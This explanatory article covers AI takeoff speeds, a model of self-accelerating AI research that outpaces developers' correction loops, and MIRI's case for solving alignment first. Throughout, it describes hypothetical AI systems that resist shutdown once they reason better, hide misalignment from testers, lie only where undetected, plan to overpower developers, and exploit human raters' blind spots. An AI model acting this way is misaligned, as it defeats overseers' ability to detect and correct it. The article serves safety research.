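# AI alignment methods meant to work under both gradual and fast capability growth

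## What gradual and fast capability growth mean

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can carry out. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned if training has given it the skill to do what people ask but also an aim other than doing it. Researchers disagree about how quickly capabilities will grow once AI reaches roughly human ability, with scenarios ranging from days to decades. Some alignment researchers look for methods that would be useful whether growth is gradual or fast.

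Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a hypothetical example of an alignment failure. Developers want an honest system, so during training they penalise it for lying, but they can only penalise the lies they catch. Training may then reward the system for avoiding lies that the developers would detect, and a system that has learned this will look honest in every test they know how to run. Training may also show the system which lies people can spot. A weak system will probably reveal the fault because it often misjudges what people will notice, but a stronger one misjudges this less often. The sooner the stronger system follows the weaker one, the less time developers have to find and repair the fault.

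### How long takeoff lasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a 2014 note for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured its speed by the time between the first AI of near-human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Their alternative end point was a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. On their scale, a fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. Slow takeoff, or gradual growth, usually also means that strong but weaker systems are in wide use before the strongest ones exist, which matters for alignment.

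Other writers set different boundaries. According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

Choosing a starting point for measuring takeoff is harder than choosing the units. AI systems overtake people at some tasks long before others, so no single moment marks "human level". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. By that measure, Davidson gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff of under one year and about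 50% to one of under three years, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. When he counted only tasks within AI research and development, from 20% of that work to all of it, his figure for under three years fell to about 30%. Both figures come from the same forecast. Davidson thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so AI will already be speeding up that research when the economy-wide measure starts. He called these probabilities unstable, but they show that estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on which tasks are counted.

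He also separates capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI could do, from impact takeoff, the growth in what it changes. For aligned AI, he guessed about three years between the 20% and 100% marks in capability. He guessed that going from deployment in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take about ten years, because new technologies spread slowly, workers resist replacement and people will hesitate to hand over decisions.

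### A definition by economic output

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts quotes a companion condition with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

"Slow" in this sense can still be very quick. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% for the world economy in recent decades. The definition also fixes only the order of events, not their duration. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year, a two-year and a one-year doubling fit into seven years, at the end of which the world produces eight times as much as at the start. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, though it leaves years rather than decades for adjustment.

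The opposite mismatch can occur too. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI may improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy, because the AI-driven part starts so small. Suppose, for illustration, that world output is 100, of which AI produces 1, and that AI's part grows fivefold every year while the rest stays constant. Total output in successive years is then 100, 104, 124, 224 and 724. AI's part grows at a constant rate, but the first one-year doubling of total output begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast.

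Defining the speed of capability growth by economic output has a weakness for alignment purposes, since a developer could hold a dangerous system that has barely affected the economy. Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity. Anyone can look up economic output, but it may rise too late to serve as a warning.

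### Arrival, duration, continuity and concentration

People arguing about takeoff often conflate four questions: when powerful AI arrives, how long takeoff lasts, whether capability grows continuously, and whether one developer gets far ahead of the rest.

Most published forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between one large expert survey and the next. That date leaves open whether the step from such machines to far stronger ones would take a week or a decade. The review therefore treats the speed of capability gain as a separate dispute from how far current methods can go and how fast AI will spread through society.

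Arrival and duration constrain each other somewhat. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from his model unless AI that can do every cognitive task is extremely difficult to build, in which case it also arrives late. An early arrival followed by a very long takeoff is therefore hard to get, at least in a model where capability depends on compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) and better algorithms.

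Carlsmith distinguishes fast takeoff from discontinuous takeoff, in which growth is much faster than one would predict from past trends, and from concentrated takeoff, in which one actor ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. He also separates these outcomes from two mechanisms that people often assume cause them. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, which then improves it further, making growth explosive for a time. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case of one system repeatedly improving itself. Either feedback loop may die out. According to Carlsmith, a takeoff could be fast without any of the other four, and serious risk from misaligned AI could arise without any of the five.

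Takeoff speed still tends to be linked to how many actors have powerful AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave it in more hands, since rivals would have time to catch up and a commercial developer would probably license out copies. A fast takeoff could still give several companies powerful AI at once if they all use similar methods and hardware.

### Speed in calendar time, continuity in inputs

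Carlsmith defines "discontinuous" growth relative to past trends. For judging alignment methods, it is more useful to define it relative to the inputs to AI progress, mainly compute and research effort. A discontinuity, or jump, is then a large gain in general capability from a small increase in inputs. A sudden improvement at one narrow task does not count. Approximate continuity is the assumption that gradual increases in inputs do not cause such jumps, however little calendar time passes.

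The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same events. If a company sets thousands of AI systems to work on AI research, its progress may rise far above the historical trend. Capability has then grown quickly relative to calendar time, but so have the inputs, and approximate continuity may hold throughout.

Davidson modelled this using "effective compute", which combines processing power with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute in training than AI able to do 20% of them. He thought the effective compute in training runs would probably rise more than fivefold a year between those two points, and could rise a hundredfold. Developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in nearly six years at the slower rate and in two years at the faster one. The gap might also be much smaller. Human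 brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson reckoned that a comparable step for an AI model would take about ten times the training compute, which developers would reach in six months at a hundredfold a year. Even assuming continuous progress, as all these cases do, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%.

Speed and continuity therefore give four combinations:

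| | Approximately continuous in inputs | Jump: large gain from a small increase in inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual: years or decades** | Developers add compute and researchers year after year, and each generation of systems is moderately better than the last. | Midway through a ten-year takeoff, a new algorithm produces a large gain in general ability on existing hardware. A shortage of chips then delays the next advance. |
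| **Fast: months, weeks or days** | AI systems take over AI research. Research effort multiplies within months, and capability rises in step with it. | One missing idea turns a mediocre system into a far superhuman one within days, on the computers it already runs on. |

Growth can be both fast and continuous, which the terms "slow" and "fast" tend to obscure. In this case, developers can still test alignment methods on systems of intermediate ability, though each generation may stay current for only a few weeks. AI research done by AI is one way such growth could happen. Davidson also expected a sudden shift of the world's existing chips into AI training to play a central part in any takeoff of under a year.

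Tests run before a jump in capability may reveal little about the system after it, even if the takeoff as a whole lasts ten years. A takeoff that long does leave time to study the new system afterwards, provided it has not already done serious harm.

### How the aim of speed-robust alignment arose

Early thinking about alignment often centered on a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Hanson argued for gradual growth, while Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump. Hanson thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning then progressed much faster than brain uploading, which made his version of gradualism look less relevant. As late as 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed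 that people working on AI safety concentrated on fast takeoff and gave much of their attention to recursive self-improvement.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano took up some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. If machine-learning systems improve step by step, alignment researchers can look for failures, such as the concealed lying in Carlsmith's example, and test fixes while the systems are still weak.

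The break with the older picture was only partial. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. At those odds, a method that needs decades of trial and error is a poor bet, and so is one that makes no use of intermediate systems, which have a two-in-three chance of being around for years. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures, including ones with very short timelines, instead of planning around a single forecast.

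The aim of speed-robust alignment research is to develop methods whose usefulness depends as little as possible on how long takeoff lasts. The term covers related aims in several research programmes, not a single school. It includes work on scalable oversight, in which overseers use AI help to judge systems more capable than themselves, and theory that assumes the worst about how a system might behave. Some developers prepare safety measures that they could put in place quickly whenever needed, and some hope to hand alignment research itself to AI systems, so that it speeds up along with everything else. Others set capability thresholds at which development must slow down or stop.

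Most of these programmes can tolerate having little time better than a sudden jump in capability. Overseers who rely on one generation of AI to check the next need the two generations to be fairly close in ability. The generations can still be close enough in a six-month takeoff if progress is approximately continuous, but not after a large enough jump, however many years remain.

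## How the speed of growth limits the time for correcting mistakes

When an AI system is misaligned, its developers have to notice the failure, find its cause, change the system and test the change. This takes time, and developers usually keep building stronger systems in the meantime. If the next system is ready before they finish, they may have to apply a fix tested on the old system to a new one in which the failure looks different.

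### The correction loop

Carlsmith's example of a system that learns to avoid only the lies its developers can detect shows what each step requires.

Noticing the failure takes human attention, because somebody has to catch the system lying, in laboratory tests or in everyday use. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe that users will probably collectively discover capabilities that a company has missed in its own model. But nobody can observe the failure until a model is capable of it, and a model too weak to guess what its readers will check cannot lie selectively.

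To find the cause of a model's false answer, researchers have to determine whether it was a lie or a mistake. They might ask the same question in many ways, compare versions of the model from different stages of training, or look for traces of the correct answer in its internal computations. These tests use compute, and skilled people have to choose them and interpret the results.

The fix might be a better way of catching lies during training, followed by more training. How long this takes depends mostly on how much training developers must repeat. Adjusting a finished model is comparatively quick, but training one from scratch takes months (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*).

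Finally, developers have to test the fix. The tests that missed the lies before cannot show that the lies have stopped, so developers need new questions whose answers they know. Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough, and if they are not, the loop starts again.

Faster computers and AI assistants can shorten much of this, but some tests take a minimum amount of time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this limit with an agent that searches for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but waits just as long for each result. Agents that identified the best hypothesis in 90% of their choices finished 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than agents that did so in 10%, depending on the setting. When each test took 100 times as long, even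 an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish.

Luuk writes about scientific discovery, but the same limit applies to a month-long safety trial. The limit affects purely digital work less, and most AI research is digital. Capability research may therefore speed up more easily than a correction process that includes long trials and human decisions.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

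Whether the loop fits into the available time depends on how fast capability grows while it runs. Shah and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion plausible and warn that it could leave developers very little calendar time to react. To show when this could happen, they use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

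A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and t is time. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, such as 10% a month. I is the research input, for example the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add at any given moment. Doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 41% faster if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. With a constant research input, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

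While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, the researchers are AI software running on a fixed stock of computing power, c. If that software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I = cA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If β is larger than λ, ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce can compensate, and growth slows down. If the two are equal, A doubles at regular intervals. If λ is larger, every gain in A speeds up the next one. This growth is hyperbolic, and it requires what economists call the returns to research, r = λ/β, to exceed 1. Davidson calls it a "software-only singularity" because it needs no additional chips.

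Mathematically, hyperbolic growth makes A infinite at a finite time. Real software would reach some limit first, but A could double many times before then, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

### Counting correction loops

Under full automation, the equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. For illustration, let λ be 1 and β be 0.75, so that r is about 1.33, and let the first doubling take six months. Each later doubling then takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before.

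If the correction loop always takes two months, developers can complete it three times during the first doubling and once during the seventh, but they can't finish it during the eighth, which lasts about 1.8 months. From then on, software efficiency more than doubles in the time it takes to correct a single failure.

Now suppose that human review always takes half a month, while the remaining month and a half of the loop speeds up in proportion to A. At first the loop shortens faster than the doublings do, and developers can complete it about five times during the fourth doubling. But they can't complete it even once during the sixteenth, which is shorter than the half month needed for review.

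| Doubling | Length in months | Fixed two-month loops that fit | Partly accelerated loops that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4th | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 8th | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 12th | 0.89 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 15th | 0.53 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 16th | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last column uses the length of the loop at the start of each doubling.

Accelerating three-quarters of the loop lets developers keep up for eight more doublings, in which efficiency rises a further 256-fold. This gains them little more than eight months, because the eighth doubling begins after about 26 months and the sixteenth after about 35. Halving the time for human review to a quarter of a month would let them keep up for another four doublings, which take about six weeks. Faster correction therefore lets developers check much more capable systems, but it does little to postpone the date when they fall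 behind.

Routine monitoring has the same problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. In this example, software efficiency doubles about twice in the first year and about twelve times in the third. Between an assessment at the end of the second year and one at the end of the third, efficiency would rise roughly 4,000-fold.

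### Estimates of the returns to research

These results depend on r being greater than 1, and nobody has established that for AI research. The best data come from computer chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured A by how much less computing later versions needed to play equally well, and I by the number of tests its developers completed each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

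With those values and full automation, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, the eighth would take nine, and a two-month correction loop would still fit into it four times. However, an r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate, so the chess data do not rule out acceleration. It is also unclear how well these data apply to AI research in general.

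Erdil and colleagues had less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. Their median estimates of r for these fields are above 1, but Shah and colleagues consider the evidence as a whole inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues' study. In the simple growth equation, growth accelerates if r is 1.25 but slows if r is 0.83, the estimate for chess. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also conclude that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

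A different method puts r almost exactly on the boundary. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both efficiency and research effort triple every year, which gives an r of 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

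Even a precise value of r would not determine how quickly doublings get shorter, because that depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is their ratio. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.3, r would again be 1.33, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before. A two-month loop would then first take longer than a doubling at the seventeenth doubling, five years after the start, instead of at the eighth, a little more than two years after the start.

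Data on past research are often not enough to estimate the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues explain that when research effort and output both grow exponentially, the data are enough to estimate only the ratio of the exponents. They found this problem in data on American productivity from 1948 to 2014, where research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 annual observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

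AI researchers are divided. In surveys that Shah and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

### Experiments and computing power

Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the growth model. It overstates acceleration because it treats progress as a product of thinking alone, although AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. It also assumes that the stock of chips stays constant, when companies will probably buy more, and this leads it to understate acceleration.

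Limited computing for experiments could be enough to reverse this result. Suppose doubling the automated workforce while keeping experimental computing fixed multiplies the research input by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent on A then falls from λ − β to 0.6λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.75, as in the worked example, it falls from 0.25 to −0.15, so each doubling of A takes 11% longer than the one before.

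Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both the need for experiments and the months that training takes. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If every doubling of A also doubled the number of useful experiments the same chips could run, the exponent would return to its original value and progress would accelerate again.

Researchers do not yet know how far AI labour can make up for scarce experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this from past data was inconclusive. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

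They also describe other bottlenecks. Automated research may still depend on people to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, training data may run short, and some algorithmic improvements may help only in ever-larger training runs. AI may also improve only part of the process. If two parts of training each use half the compute, making one of them need almost none can at most double overall efficiency. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down once the other part used most of the compute.

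A short spurt of growth can still leave developers enough time to correct mistakes. In the worked example, efficiency has to rise 128-fold before a doubling becomes too short for the two-month correction loop. If the spurt ended after a tenfold gain, developers would have less time per doubling than before, but still enough to complete the loop.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that progress from this feedback will look closer to linear than exponential, because more work is lost or repeated as companies add AI agents and computing to a problem. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach the opposite conclusion with a broader model that includes research in other sectors and lets higher economic output fund more research. In their simulation, if software research is fully automated and research elsewhere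 is 5% automated, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

These models differ mainly in their assumptions about bottlenecks, and existing data provide little evidence about which assumptions are right. The worked example is therefore best treated as a case to prepare for, and its central numbers could be too high or too low.

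### The pace of progress in 2026

People still do part of AI research, so the equation for full automation does not yet describe it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from partial automation is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The other common measure is the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Cunningham and colleagues caution that both measures have flaws.

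Their test multiplies three quantities: the returns to research, the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and the number of index points gained per unit of growth in the logarithm of software efficiency. Growth sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They put the returns to research at 1 and the number of points gained at about 6.5. An extra index point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

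They roughly estimated the actual increase using models built by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff using a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

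The 9% is uncertain, partly because it combines a productivity figure for one model with an index score for another. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because faster engineers do not raise total research effort in proportion, since experiments also use computing power. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect of each additional point to be growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, above the threshold.

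With the slope of 6.5, each doubling of software efficiency in the worked example corresponds to about 4.5 index points, more than four times the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Developers who could not complete one correction loop per doubling would be applying lessons from one system to another at least 4.5 points stronger.

Other evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues indicates that AI is contributing more to AI research:

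- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

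None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model arrives. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and AI coders can use more computing than their contribution to progress justifies. Recent systems often outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that existing evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but do not establish how an improvement in AI research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

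In a note for METR (2026), two of the Cunningham paper's authors call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They are most uncertain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

Better measurements would have to come largely from AI companies. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid capability gains. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to track it, but that competition gives each company a reason to keep the figures private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

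In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. If that happened, each doubling of effective compute would take a third as long, so a two-month correction loop would take up as much of a doubling as a six-month loop did before.

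## Solving alignment before capabilities grow

If capability growth could outrun the correction loop, researchers might try to finish the essential alignment work before that growth begins. This solve-first approach holds that a sufficient solution to alignment must exist before capabilities pass a dangerous level. Its best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. He set out the case in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can learn and reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can.

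Yudkowsky would accept as a success an AGI that carried out one very large task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is solvable, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that they have limited time to work out what that textbook would contain, because other developers will catch up with whoever is in the lead. He guesses that two years after one developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it.

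### The argument in four steps

The case for solving alignment in advance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers must align a dangerous system on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again.
2. Failures in strong systems differ in kind from failures in weak ones, so fixing the weak systems does not fix the strong ones.
3. Capabilities generalise further than alignment does. When a system becomes able to handle situations unlike its training, its skills carry over but its good behaviour does not.
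4. Developers therefore cannot rely on trial and error, and need to understand how to align a dangerous system before they run one.

A try is "critical" when the system is so capable that a misaligned version would kill everyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that could break into other people's computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. Below that level developers can fail repeatedly, and he agrees that they can learn many things from weaker systems. At the critical level they get only one try. If each design had a 20% chance of working, a team that could test ten unrelated designs would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 20% for a team with a single try.

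Developers face a first critical try whether takeoff lasts a week or thirty years. A long takeoff only gives them more practice beforehand, and premise 2 is a reason to doubt how much that practice would help. Some failures require opportunities that weak systems never have. For example, a plan to overpower its developers is no use to a system until it could succeed, so Yudkowsky expects systems to seriously consider it only once they are already dangerous. Developers can stage a fake opportunity and train a weak system not to take it, but he thinks this would produce a local patch that would almost certainly break in a far more intelligent system.

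Other failures may exist earlier but stay hidden. Once a system can deliberately look more aligned than it is, its behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of its alignment. Yudkowsky asks how many alignment problems will first appear after that point. Without knowing the order in which problems and this ability will appear, he guesses that the ability comes about halfway through. If there were 20 problems, about ten would arise only in systems that could already hide them. His argument requires only that some serious problems appear after systems gain this ability.

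Developers could try to provoke problems in the laboratory that would otherwise appear late. Yudkowsky says they would have to predict every dangerous problem, reproduce each one in a weak system, and find solutions that still work when the real problem appears. He doubts they would manage all three.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, calls the moment described in premise 3 the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually train a system that can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats. He predicts that the system's alignment will fail to keep up with its capabilities.

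Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and make plans that work. When false beliefs lead a system to make bad predictions, training corrects those beliefs. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But an accurate thinker can pursue almost any aim, and Soares sees no comparable force that draws a system towards the aims its developers intend.

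He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking hinders nearly every aim and a system that reasons better has more grounds to avoid it. The training to accept shutdown fails, because the system can achieve almost nothing once it is shut down, and it sees this more clearly as its reasoning improves.

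Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but those people evolved hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to maximise their descendants. In their ancestral environment the difference hardly mattered. Once people could reason about reproduction, they invented contraception and kept enjoying good food. They became able to reach the Moon, but their behaviour drifted away from what selection had favoured.

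Natural selection is only one case, and it has no foresight. Soares grants that human developers have a better chance, because they can anticipate the difficulty and adjust the training. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of his essay, stresses that the claim is about the mechanism that makes alignment break, not a pattern anyone has observed in AI systems.

Soares's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. People outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own minds, and he has in mind a similar difference in general intelligence. It is less clear whether his argument depends on a jump in capability. If many abilities improve at once, many safeguards may fail at once, and Yudkowsky expects something like this after a sharp gain. But better reasoning could also undermine safeguards one at a time while capabilities grow more or less continuously. Developers would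 then have a chance to notice the first failures, unless the system could already hide them.

Premise 3 is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects systems to do well on moral questions before a sharp left turn, so he does not count it as evidence against him when a language model answers them as well as it answers others. He would reconsider if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he cannot say precisely which ones. He admits that people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late, and calls this property of his theory inconvenient.

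### What researchers would have to produce

Soares wants a reliable way to point a very capable system at a chosen target, which he considers harder than choosing the target. Neither he nor Yudkowsky is asking for a proof of safety, which Soares calls a silly aim. Yudkowsky's test case is to have an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing more. Copying the cells requires great ability. Getting strawberries and not something else shows that the developers can direct the system, and its stopping shows that they can limit it.

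Yudkowsky thinks aligning a weak system would not be enough, because somebody else would soon build a stronger one. He thinks the first developers with AGI must use it for a "pivotal" task that prevents this. To show roughly how powerful the aligned system would have to be, he uses the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he does not recommend doing so.

MIRI's technical answer was agent foundations, a research programme that studies mathematically how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and change its own design. A theorem about all agents of a certain kind would also cover the very intelligent ones, and mathematicians could prove it before anyone built them. If the theory were complete before capabilities grew, the speed of that growth would not matter.

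One problem is how to build an agent that accepts being shut down. Suppose that an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task, and that a button switches it off. If it scores 0 for being switched off, it gains by disabling the button. If it scores 20, it gains by getting somebody to press the button. If the two scores are equal, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it then builds a helper program, it will leave out the button if that saves a little effort. MIRI's researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it, and Yudkowsky reports that they failed.

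Another problem is how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, which would matter greatly if AI systems designed their own replacements. Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The agent cannot check every action in advance, because a smarter successor will think of actions the agent would not. It has to argue more generally that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe.

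If both agents use the same formal system of logic, T, this argument relies on the principle that any statement T proves is true. For a particular statement φ (phi), such as "this action is safe", the principle reads:

if T proves φ, then φ

Suppose an agent and its successor both reason in a formal system T. Ideally, the agent would prove in T that any action its successor proves safe is in fact safe. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. If T is strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. The agent would therefore have to prove each action safe itself, which is the work it wanted to leave to its successor. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but in a chain of such successors, each would reason in a weaker system than the last.

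Developers train present AI systems rather than writing their aims down as a table of scores, and these systems do not choose their actions by formal proof. Yudkowsky says there is no general method for putting a particular aim into a trained network or checking that it is there. A formula for safe shutdown would therefore be only part of a solution. The theory does not depend on the details of any one system, which is an advantage but also makes it difficult to apply.

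### Failures that repetition does not reveal

Yudkowsky does not think a slow takeoff would weaken the case, although developers could then repeat the correction loop many times. He writes that having only one critical try would be a terrifying challenge even with unlimited time. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a different reason for doubting that slow growth is enough. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it, but his *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes several ways in which they may never see what goes wrong.

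Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human ratings works the same way. Like the penalties for lying in Carlsmith's example, it favours whatever faults the raters overlook, even when the system is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose.

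More time does not help here, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system has 100 faults, raters can see 80 of them, and each round of training removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, two or three visible faults remain, along with all 20 hidden ones. If one in ten of the apparent repairs only hides the fault, the number of hidden faults rises to about 28. The system now looks nearly perfect to raters, and further rounds will change little, whether each takes a week or a year.

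Developers may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works as promised, but people could easily turn it into a bomb, and nobody asks about that risk. An AI adviser might raise it, but users would have to know whether to believe the adviser. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily tell whether to believe an adviser who warned of an explosion or one who described a harmless ceremony.

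Some goals also can't be measured well enough for trial and error to work. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't test in the same way whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. A system trained on what is measurable may become very good at persuading Bob without getting any better at helping him decide.

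Takeoff speed matters more in another of Wentworth's examples, leaded petrol. It made engines run better, but its harm to people took decades to show up. Only a very long and very large test would have found it. In a thirty-year takeoff, people might notice a similar AI harm in time to correct it, but in a one-year takeoff they would not. Slow growth therefore helps with delayed harms, but does little about faults that training hides or questions that nobody asks.

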